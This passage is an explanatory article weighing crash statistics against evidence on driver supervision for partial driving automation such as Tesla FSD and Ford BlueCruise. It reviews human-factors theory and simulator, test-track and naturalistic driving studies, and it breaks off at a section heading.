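# Judging driver-assistance systems by their crash record or by how well drivers understand and supervise them

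## What driver-assistance systems do and the two ways of judging them

A driver-assistance system takes on some of the work of driving while a person stays in charge. Simple versions warn of a hazard or brake in an emergency. The dispute is about partial automation, which steers and controls speed at the same time while the driver must supervise continuously and remains responsible. Examples include Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and Ford's BlueCruise. Most carmakers now offer such a system in at least some models, according to Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. Engineers, insurers, campaigners and regulators disagree about how to tell whether such a system is safe enough. Some would judge it by the crashes of cars that use it, and others by whether ordinary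 drivers understand it, trust it no more than it deserves and keep watching the road.

### A motorway trip

Suppose a commuter drives a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US federal crash investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how this car's version of BlueCruise works.

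Once the driver has steered onto the motorway and set a cruising speed, adaptive cruise control works the throttle and brakes. It holds the chosen speed on an open road, drops back behind slower traffic to keep a set gap, and speeds up again when the lane clears. Lane centring steers the car, using a windscreen camera to detect the painted lines. BlueCruise combines the two and starts only if lines are visible on both sides, the car is in the middle of its lane, and the driver is looking ahead with hands putting some force on the wheel.

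In the hands-on mode, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. If the car detects no force on the wheel for 15 seconds, it shows a visual warning, followed by escalating alerts. A hands-free mode, marked by a different dashboard icon, is available on certain motorways that Ford calls Blue Zones, for which the car carries detailed maps. In this mode, drivers may let go of the wheel but must still watch the road. In both modes, the driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head, and it issues an alert when the driver looks away from the road ahead for more than five continuous seconds.

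Control can pass back to the driver at almost any point. BlueCruise needs visible lane lines throughout, and a closed or narrowed lane in roadworks will typically end hands-free driving. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches from hands-free to hands-on mode, and the driver must immediately hold the wheel again.

Suppose a car has broken down in the lane ahead. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors too easily mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not responded enough. But it needs strong evidence from radar and camera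 combined, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stopped car when approaching it at high speed in the dark. The driver can also switch emergency braking off until the car is next started, and BlueCruise will run without it. In practice the driver has to notice the stopped car and brake, perhaps after an hour in which the car has done all the braking.

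FSD extends this arrangement to ordinary streets. *Article 39*, the safety case Tesla published to support European approval, describes a neural network that learned to imitate human driving and works from eight cameras. The car changes lanes, takes exits, responds to traffic lights, goes round roundabouts and turns at junctions, starting many of these manoeuvres without a command from the driver. A cabin camera and a steering-wheel sensor check that the driver is paying attention. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the car shows a "Take Over Immediately" message and slows to a stop. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026 after German objections. The American name is unchanged.

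### The levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for these systems comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an engineers' association. The standard divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, speed control, and detecting and responding to objects and events. The level of automation depends on which of these the driver does and which the system does.

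| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn or brake briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Watch for hazards, supervise, step in |
| 3 | All the driving, under set conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
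| 4 | All the driving under set conditions, including a safe stop if something fails | Nothing |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a typical human driver could manage | Nothing |

Mercedes-Benz brought the first Level 3 system to American buyers in the 2024 model year. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4, and no Level 5 system exists.

A system's level reflects what its designers intended. Tesla relies on this in its European safety case, arguing that FSD remains Level 2 as long as Tesla intends a driver to supervise it, however well it handles city driving. The driver's role also depends on what is expected of them. SAE International says a person who stops watching the road while cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". The label "Level 2" therefore identifies who should be watching the road, but it isn't evidence that anyone is.

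### Why results for one kind of system do not carry over to another

Automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warnings and similar crash-avoidance features fall outside Levels 1 to 5 because they act only for a moment and leave the driving to the human. Many of them reduce crashes. Mueller cites IIHS research in which forward-collision warning with automatic braking halved rear-end crashes, and braking systems that recognise pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27 percent. The institute found that partial automation brought no reduction beyond what crash-avoidance features already deliver. It also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities and years.

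These results come from systems that divide the driving differently between person and machine. Emergency braking backs up someone who is driving. Partial automation changes that person's job from driving to watching, so its crash record reflects both the software and the person supervising it. A driverless car has no supervisor to catch its errors before they cause crashes. Waymo's figures therefore cannot show that a Tesla is safe once its driver has stopped watching. A low crash rate for supervised Teslas also cannot show that the same software could safely drive alone, because the rate leaves out the errors that drivers caught.

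Cars with partial automation typically also have crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking, so comparing them with older cars that have neither will make partial automation look responsible for benefits that came from emergency braking. The IIHS avoided this problem by comparing vehicles from the same manufacturers that all had crash-avoidance features, some with partial automation and some without.

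Motorway systems can also save only a limited number of lives, because motorways are already fairly safe. Mueller cites an estimate that flawless automation on every mile of US interstate would cut road deaths by at most 17 percent. A system that works in cities could save more people, but it could also fail in more ways.

### The case for the crash record

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put this view in moral terms in 2016. In *Master Plan, Part Deux* he wrote that partial automation, "when used correctly", was already much safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to hold it back for fear of bad press or lawsuits. His position had not softened by October 2026, when the headline of IBTimes UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026) carried his warning that delayed approval "will cost lives".

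The reasoning for judging systems by their crash record does not depend on Tesla. Road-safety policy exists to prevent deaths and injuries, and attention matters only as a means to that. People who drive without assistance also text, drink and doze. The crash rate of assisted driving already includes crashes caused by inattention that the assistance encouraged, so a regulator who also penalizes a system for inattentive users counts the same harm twice. Suppose that ordinary driving produces 100 injury crashes over some distance, and assisted driving produces 60 over the same distance on the same roads, with drivers who pay half as much attention. Requiring attentive drivers before allowing the system would then mean accepting 40 preventable crashes. Tesla says the real figures are similar, with 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than in manually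 driven Teslas with crash-avoidance features.

The comparison is the weak point because it holds only if exposure, the amount and kind of driving over which the crashes are counted, is similar on both sides. Musk's phrase "when used correctly" adds a second condition, and his critics want to measure whether drivers meet it.

### The case for supervision

Critics start from the fact that the crash rate of partial automation depends on two parties. In simplified form:

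crashes per mile = hazards the system mishandles per mile × share of these that the driver fails to catch × share of the missed ones that end in a crash

Better software reduces the number of hazards the system mishandles, but may increase the share of those hazards that drivers miss. If engineers halve the number of mishandled hazards, but drivers go from missing one in a hundred to missing one in twenty-five, the crash rate doubles. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety campaign group in Brussels, argues in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that people usually supervise a system less well the more capable it appears. The share of hazards drivers miss can also change as owners get used to the car, as less careful people buy it, or as an update changes its behaviour, which makes last year's crash rate a poor guide to next year's.

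Crash statistics also accumulate slowly, especially for deaths. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved the system in April 2026, reports about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) on Dutch roads "without any relevant incidents". At the American rate that Musk quoted in 2016, one death per 89 million miles, about a sixth of a death would be expected over that distance with ordinary human drivers. A system twice as deadly would most likely have recorded no deaths either.

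A fault in supervision can be found much sooner. The NTSB found that a brief glance at the road restarted the five-second timer in Ford's driver monitoring system, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. Anyone with a test car could have found this before a crash. On this view, a manufacturer is responsible for foreseeable misuse, meaning use against the instructions that it could have expected and designed against, and a regulator can act before anyone dies.

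The supervision test is also incomplete, because nobody has established how much attention is enough, and a measure of supervision is useful only to the extent that it is connected with crashes. If drivers grew steadily less attentive over billions of comparable miles and injuries kept falling, it would be hard to keep calling the system unsafe. That system would pass a test based on its crash record but fail one based on supervision. The two views also differ on a system that drivers understand and supervise well but that prevents no crashes. Supporters of the supervision test could accept it as a harmless convenience, while the argument from lives saved gives no reason to deploy it quickly.

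### What "trust and understanding" means

Public confidence is the general public's opinion of the technology, which most people have never used. Advertising can raise it and news of a crash can lower it without any change in how owners drive. It matters for sales and politics but is weak evidence about safety.

A driver has calibrated trust when their trust in a system matches what it can do. This shows in their behavior, such as how long they look away and how soon they brake. Mueller cites studies in which people who trusted a system too much did not intervene even though they saw the hazard. Drivers who trust a system too little may switch off features that would protect them. In a 2023 check of more than 2,000 cars at dealerships, emergency braking was on in 93 percent, but of the cars with only a lane-departure warning, 57 percent had it on.

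A questionnaire could test whether drivers know a system's limits, for example whether the Ford driver knows that the cruise control may not slow for a stopped car at 70 mph. But a driver who knows this may still look at a phone, and one who doesn't may stay alert out of general wariness, so knowledge and attention have to be measured separately.

Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely than its true reliability warrants, usually after long use without trouble. Mode confusion is a false belief about whether a system is active, which of its modes is active, or what that mode will do. For example, a commuter may pass 80 mph, where the hands-free mode switches off, and keep both hands in their lap because they believe it is still on.

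### Who leans which way

Tesla argues mainly from collision rates. In its European safety case, however, it also says that driver monitoring and driver education help make FSD safe, and it objects to any evaluation based only on the car's manoeuvres.

The IIHS leans towards judging systems by how well drivers supervise them. Since 2024 it has rated the safeguards in partial automation, based on Mueller's research, while its crash studies have not established whether the technology improves safety. The NTSB, which investigates crashes and issues recommendations but cannot make rules, leans the same way. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in March 2026 that these systems work mainly as "convenience features rather than safety enhancements", a remark that ETSC quotes with approval. If she is right, the systems save no lives that could offset any harm from poor supervision. ETSC is the firmest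 critic, though it also appeals to outcomes. In a letter about FSD, it complained that no public evidence showed that the system added any benefit to the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires, or that it created no new risks.

Most regulators use both tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own products, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards and investigates defects afterwards. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle or system before sale, a process called type approval. If a technology does not fit the existing rules, the applicant must show at least an equivalent level of safety, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom. That wording does not specify how to measure safety. EU member states may vote on Tesla's system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

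The Dutch approval that led to this vote drew on both kinds of evidence. RDW compared data from test cars running FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. But RDW says FSD is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems because of the "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver".

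## Why people supervise automation badly: theory and controlled experiments

RDW's reliance on strict driver monitoring assumes that people can supervise a machine well as long as something keeps them looking at the road. Psychologists had reasons to doubt this long before cars could steer themselves, mostly from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about plants where a control system ran the process and a human operator stood by in case of trouble. She argued that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator mostly watches, and occasionally has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

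Taking over requires physical skills that fade without use. An expert who has only watched for a year may handle the controls like a beginner, just when the situation calls for more skill than usual. Taking over also requires knowing what is currently happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over immediately has to act on very little information.

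Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Plant managers tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a written log, but she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

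Skill loss is a smaller worry for most of today's drivers, who have years of manual driving behind them, than for people who will learn to drive with the system on. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators, since the first still had skills from manual work. The shortage of time is worse on the road than in a plant. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The Ford's approach to the stopped car is a case of this kind, because the driver has only seconds to respond.

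Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that human, because the job provides little practice. Buyers of cars with partial automation typically get only an owner's manual and perhaps a demonstration at the dealership.

### Complacency as a division of attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and attributes it to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. Someone who must keep correcting two dials by hand while automation controls a third will check the third less and less. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not prevent it.

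On this account, complacency is more a way of saving attention than a form of laziness, since checking the automated task has hardly ever turned up a problem. In a car, the competing task may be using a phone or looking after a child in the back seat. But the vigilance experiments suggest that even a driver with nothing else to do will supervise badly, because boredom may make their attention drift. Banning phones addresses distraction but may do nothing about boredom.

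According to a lecture published by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it performs correctly and greater problems when it fails. The lecturer also argued that transparency, meaning displays that help people follow what the automation is doing, could reduce the problems without losing the benefits. If that is right, poor supervision results partly from the automation's design.

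### Mode errors and miscalibrated trust

In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots who used flight computers with many modes. The pilots could operate the computers, but they lost track of which mode was active or what it would do next, especially when the computer changed mode without a command. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person thinks is active but is wrong in the actual one. On the Airbus A320, for example, pilots used the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent. In 1992 a crew approaching Strasbourg probably meant to command an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the other mode, the same digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain.

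A similar error could happen in a car. Suppose a driver is using lane centring and cruise control, and the painted lines fade before a junction. Lane centring switches off but cruise control stays on, and a small icon turns from green to grey. The driver feels almost no difference, because the car still holds its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead, and on a straight road it stays in its lane for several seconds even without lane centring. At the next bend, the driver waits for the wheel to turn, not realising that lane centring is off.

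Confusing displays can make automation harder to supervise. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), a study for NHTSA, describes a simulator experiment by Banks and Stanton at a steady 70 mph. Drivers checked the display to learn whether they or the automation had control, but the display confused them. Nearly a quarter failed to regain control after a request to intervene.

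John Lee and Katrina See discussed calibrated trust in *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review, and argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than more trust. They also asked how finely trust varies with the situation. A driver may have roughly the right opinion of a system overall and still trust it as much in roadworks as on a clear motorway, or trust its braking because its steering is good. The driver's average trust would then look correct even though they misjudged the system in the situations that matter.

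### Errors multiplied by misses

All these theories predict that supervision gets worse as automation gets better, but none predicts by how much, and the dispute over driver assistance depends largely on that. The formula in the previous section reduces to two terms. Let *f* be the number of errors per million miles that end in a crash unless the driver acts, and *m* the share of those that the driver misses. The crash rate from such errors is then *f* × *m*. The numbers below are invented.

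| Errors per million miles (*f*) | Share the driver misses (*m*) | Crashes per million miles (*f* × *m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |

If engineers cut the errors from 100 to 10 and drivers become five times as likely to miss each one, crashes still fall by half. If drivers become twenty times as likely to miss each one, crashes double. The break-even point is a miss rate of 10 percent, where the tenfold increase in the miss rate cancels the tenfold reduction in errors.

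More generally, suppose that *m* rises in proportion to *f*<sup>−*a*</sup> as the software improves, where *a* measures how strongly drivers relax. The crash rate is then proportional to *f*<sup>1−*a*</sup>, so better software lowers it if *a* is below 1 and raises it if *a* is above 1. In the table, the rise in *m* from 1 to 5 percent corresponds to an *a* of about 0.7, and the rise from 1 to 20 percent to about 1.3. Bainbridge's irony implies only that *a* is above zero, which is consistent with either result.

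Those who favour the crash record look at the product of the error rate and *m*, because *m* alone can mislead badly. A system that made one error per ten million miles, with drivers who missed half of those errors, would fail any test of supervision, but it would produce 0.05 crashes per million miles, a tenth of the best figure in the table.

Critics watch *m*, the share of errors that drivers miss, because a crash rate can go out of date when the roads, drivers or software change. The system that makes 10 errors per million miles, with drivers who miss 5 percent of them, has a crash rate of 0.5 per million miles. If its owners start using it in a city where it makes 100 errors per million miles, and they still miss 5 percent, the rate rises to 5. If the maker sells it to less careful people who miss 15 percent, the rate on the old roads rises to 1.5. If an update halves the original errors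 but drivers relax and miss 20 percent, the rate rises to 1. A regulator who knew only the original rate could not have predicted any of these changes.

Two systems with the same crash rate can respond differently when supervision gets worse. A cruder system that makes 50 errors per million miles, with drivers who miss 1 percent of them, also produces 0.5 crashes per million miles. But if both groups of drivers start missing 10 percent, the cruder system's rate rises to 5 and the better system's to only 1. Good software therefore gives some protection against bad supervision. This supports Tesla's side, and it can be easy to overlook when discussing the irony of automation.

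The formula omits crashes unrelated to the system's errors, crashes that assistance prevents, and crashes a driver causes by overriding a system that was right. The value of *m* also varies with the situation, since a driver will catch a slow drift towards the kerb more often than a stopped lorry that comes into view two seconds ahead.

In at least one experiment, drivers with more reliable equipment had more collisions. In a simulator study by Bliss and Acton, which Russell and colleagues review, collision alarms were accurate 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. Drivers with the least reliable alarms responded to fewer of them, but they checked their mirrors more carefully before swerving and hit approaching vehicles less often than drivers whose alarms were always right. The study tested a warning system, not partial automation, so it shows that this pattern can occur but gives little indication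 of how often.

### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

An experimenter can stage an error and count how many people miss it, which gives *m* directly for that hazard. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, did this at a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees whose work did not involve developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo whose automation followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h, keeping its lane and distance almost perfectly. Then the car ahead swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react.

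The first 30 drivers received only a general instruction to supervise, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds, and 11 did so for more than eight. The driver who looked away longest spent 39.6 seconds looking at the centre of the steering wheel. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Six steered around it, but only one did so before the automatic braking began.

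For the other 76 drivers, the researchers added safeguards and removed automatic braking. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual about their duty to supervise, and a warning appeared if they looked away too long. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, with videos, in which they learned that the system did not detect objects on the road. Sixteen of them crashed. In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle.

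The reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road, and none of the 16 drivers with the manual looked away for more than eight seconds. But all five drivers who hit the bag had been looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. In interviews, drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it would not act. Victor and colleagues concluded that a supervisor needs to understand that action is necessary as well as look at the threat.

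Their own data qualify that conclusion. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 38 percent had glanced away at least once in the last five seconds, against 7 percent of those who avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, also cite an analysis in which 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Attention still mattered, although even a good deal of it did not guarantee that a driver would avoid a crash.

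Pipkorn and colleagues went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and timed each one's first sign of surprise, hand movement, steering and braking. Those who crashed were generally late at every stage, and some hit the obstacle without touching the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. This fits Lee and See's theory, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had hit the obstacle without braking had a reason to say that they trusted the car.

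A rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel made no visible difference to crashes. Nine of the 30 trained drivers under that rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel at the time. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit, since reliably detecting a fall in crashes from 30 to 15 percent would take about 120 drivers in each group. In a simulator study by Hussain and colleagues, drivers reacted faster to unannounced failures with hands-on partial automation than with hands-off.

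There are two further reasons for caution. No group met the obstacle while driving manually, so we can't tell how much of the 28 percent was due to the automation. Some of the drivers who crashed also said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. However, Russell and colleagues cite early simulator studies with a similar result, in which 40 percent of drivers could not intervene in time when adaptive cruise control failed.

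### What training leads drivers to expect

Victor's trained drivers had heard accurate information about the system, but half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced them more. Russell and colleagues tested what happens when the training is wrong. They modified the steering of an Infiniti to perform at either a high or a low level, and they described it to drivers as either highly capable or limited. Some of the 96 drivers therefore heard an accurate description, while others heard one that overstated or understated the car's ability. The drivers went first on public roads and then on a test track in Virginia, where they also sent text messages and watched videos. Partway through, either the car left its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

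On public roads, drivers who had heard the more generous description took their hands off the wheel more, even when that description was false. But neither the description nor the car's actual ability affected how quickly drivers responded when they unexpectedly met a slow vehicle. Several were looking at the vehicle but did not brake, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". Adaptive cruise control slowed the car for them, so no harm resulted.

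After the surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more. Their stated trust did not fall significantly, so questionnaires alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

In an earlier simulator study, Beggiato and Krems gave each driver one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: a correct one, an idealised one that left out its failures, or one that listed problems that would never occur. The drivers' expectations differed at first, then moved towards the system's real behaviour as they used it. But using a system corrects only the beliefs that are tested along the way. In another simulator study, Itoh found that drivers who had repeatedly watched cruise control handle a car slowing to a stop came to expect, wrongly, that it would also brake for a car that was already stationary. Ford's system has the same limit at motorway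 speed.

A product name may raise drivers' expectations much as a generous description does. But Russell and colleagues varied what drivers heard in training, not the system's name, and the evidence on names comes largely from surveys.

### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

If drivers can watch an obstacle and still hit it, researchers need to measure where drivers look and how they respond separately. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) measured both in 48 regular drivers, using a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The drivers travelled through a simulated city at 30 mph, by day and after dark, sometimes driving manually and sometimes supervising the automation with their hands off the wheel. Each drive lasted about nine minutes and included three road users who created a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into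 the road, and three who might have created one but stopped. The researchers told the drivers that the automation would not respond to any hazard.

Eye-tracking glasses showed no difference between supervising and manual drivers in how soon they first looked at the real hazards. The supervising drivers looked at one of the harmless pedestrians half a second sooner, but they responded to the real hazards 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later, depending on the hazard. When a pedestrian approached from the left, manual drivers typically reacted about half a second before the person became a hazard, while supervising drivers reacted about 0.4 seconds after. At 30 mph, a car travels about 12 metres in the 0.9 seconds between those reactions.

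Complacency is an unlikely explanation, because these drivers knew the car would not save them and had something to watch for about every minute. They may have been waiting until they were sure they needed to intervene, since intervening meant switching the automation off. The measurement may also exaggerate the gap, because Lee and colleagues counted any turn of the wheel beyond two degrees as a reaction, and a person steering by hand may turn it that far in ordinary driving.

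The simulator studies in their review of earlier work had found no major difference in hazard perception between manual driving and partial automation, a better result than the theory would suggest. In one of these studies, Greenlee and colleagues asked drivers to press a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall performance did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving, but it declined faster under automation, so a shorter study might have found no harm.

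### Designs that keep the driver involved, and cases where assistance helped

So far, *m* has been treated as a consequence of how reliable the system is, but it also depends on how the car divides the work. In traded control, either the driver or the automation steers, and the driver takes over by pushing firmly enough on the wheel. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel all the time, so the driver can feel how the automation is steering and correct it continuously.

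*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulator in Delft. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual-reality headset and steered past slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every automated run, the system failed to detect one motorcyclist and headed for a collision without warning. Under shared control, people reacted 1.3 standard deviations sooner and kept a larger time margin before a collision.

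The result supports the NASA lecturer's view that better information could limit the damage from automation failures, but George and colleagues stress that it is preliminary. They defined the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, which could account for part of the difference. They also left out the warnings that a real traded-control system might give. The drivers knew that the automation could fail, and it failed every time.

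George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of having sufficient control, the opposite of what they had predicted. They suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. Whatever the reason, the finding is a problem for judging systems by how drivers feel about them, because a designer who aimed only for high ratings of control could reward late reactions.

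Simpler assistance has produced some benefits. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) studied 29 people in a simulator in Liège who could use adaptive cruise control whenever they liked. On half of the six drives, a voice gave them sums such as 83 + 42 to solve aloud. The sums did not change how often or how long they used the system. They used it about 42 percent of the time in heavy traffic with roadworks, compared with 52 percent on the quietest drives, which looks like sensible judgement.

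With cruise control on, the car also wandered less within its lane. In light traffic without distraction, the standard deviation of its lane position fell from 67 to 51 centimetres. But it also wandered less when drivers were doing mental arithmetic, which is unlikely to make driving safer, so steadiness in the lane is weak evidence of safe driving.

The figures for speed are even more sensitive to the choice of measure. In the same conditions, drivers were strictly within the limit 92 percent of the time without cruise control and 39 percent with it. When the researchers allowed speeds up to 5 percent over the limit, the figures were 96 and 98 percent. The simulated cruise control tended to run slightly above its set speed, and some drivers may have set it a little high. Halin and colleagues staged no failures, and their drivers still had to steer. The study therefore shows that a distracted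 person can use cruise control sensibly, but not how that person would supervise a car that also steers.

### From the test track to the road

None of these experiments yields a value of *m* usable in the formula for a real car. Even in the best-known result, where 21 of 76 drivers crashed, the true share under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent. The participants were Volvo staff, people around a Dutch university, or members of the public who came in for an afternoon, and few if any had used the system under test for months.

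How these experiments are staged matters more than their sample size. At 10 errors per million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every eight years. The Leeds drivers met a possible hazard about every minute, and the Delft drivers met a failure in every automated run, each of which lasted less than two minutes. People who expect trouble that often will watch more closely than owners do, so such experiments probably understate *m*. Other features have the opposite effect. Participants trust the experimenter to keep them safe, they are using an unfamiliar car, and researchers choose hazards that are hard to catch because easy ones would show nothing.

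Long use could also improve or worsen supervision. Beggiato and Krems's drivers learned what their system could do by using it, and Russell's became more attentive after one bad moment. An owner whose car often makes small, harmless mistakes may therefore learn to supervise it better than drivers in a laboratory do. But as the software improves, those mistakes become rarer and the owner has fewer chances to learn.

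## How drivers behave with these systems on ordinary roads

Researchers use naturalistic driving studies, a method that came from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, to see how people supervise a car they have had for weeks. They fit the car with cameras and a data recorder and lend it to a volunteer, who drives it to work as usual. The cameras typically film the driver, the dashboard and the road ahead, while the recorder logs speed, position and whether the automation is on. Trained coders then review the video, sometimes frame by frame, and record where the driver looks, whether their hands are on the wheel, and whether they are using a phone or eating.

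These studies measure behaviour that probably affects *m*, the share of the system's errors that drivers miss, but they do not measure *m* itself because the researchers do not stage hazards. Darkness and sunglasses can hide drivers' eyes from the camera, and video cannot show whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

### Distraction over the first month

Researchers from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Boston commuters a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that these drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement over a month with the system. By the end of the month, they were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

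In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups, and each driver had the car for four weeks. Coders marked about 139 hours of motorway driving, or 8,600 miles. The table gives the share of time that drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, a touchscreen or a hairbrush.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
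|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B at first did less of these tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they did more. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on these tasks from the start. Its members drove more than the others, had newer software, and had training that stressed the system's benefits. The researchers could not separate these influences.

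The figures for groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes, so one driver eating a meal could change the results. Group B's increase in distraction came entirely from eating, grooming and similar tasks, while its use of phones and screens fell. Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, but it had so few drivers that its higher distraction in the last two weeks, compared with manual driving, could be due to chance.

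Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they did so on quiet, straight stretches of road where they would have been distracted anyway, the system will appear to have caused that distraction.

### A day each week without automation

For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) at the University of Utah lent each of 30 commuters one of five models from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan for six to eight weeks. The drivers had to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day each week. Coders marked 297 hours of motorway video, 124 of them with automation on. They first watched with tape over the automation status on the monitor, so that their expectations could not influence what they marked.

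Drivers did more secondary tasks and showed more signs of fatigue with automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but neither was significantly more common than on the days without automation. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from when drivers chose to use the system, which they did less in heavy traffic, roadworks and bad weather. Texting increased after the first week, but there was no sign that it increased more with automation than without. Drivers may simply relax as they get used to a borrowed car and its cameras.

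If anything, the comparison was biased against automation, because the days without it included difficult stretches where drivers would have switched it off and probably put their phones away. That makes the lack of a clear difference more reassuring. Reagan and colleagues also cite road tests from the same Utah project in which drivers' mental workload after six weeks of practice was higher with automation than without it.

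This is the best evidence here on whether automation causes distraction, because of the random assignment, and it gives little support to the large increases in the Volvo trial. But the coders counted tasks such as texting and navigation, so they would have missed a driver gazing at the scenery. The cars' warnings to inattentive drivers also became more frequent over the weeks, which Cooper and colleagues took as a sign that drivers were changing how they paid attention.

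### Learning how long the car will wait

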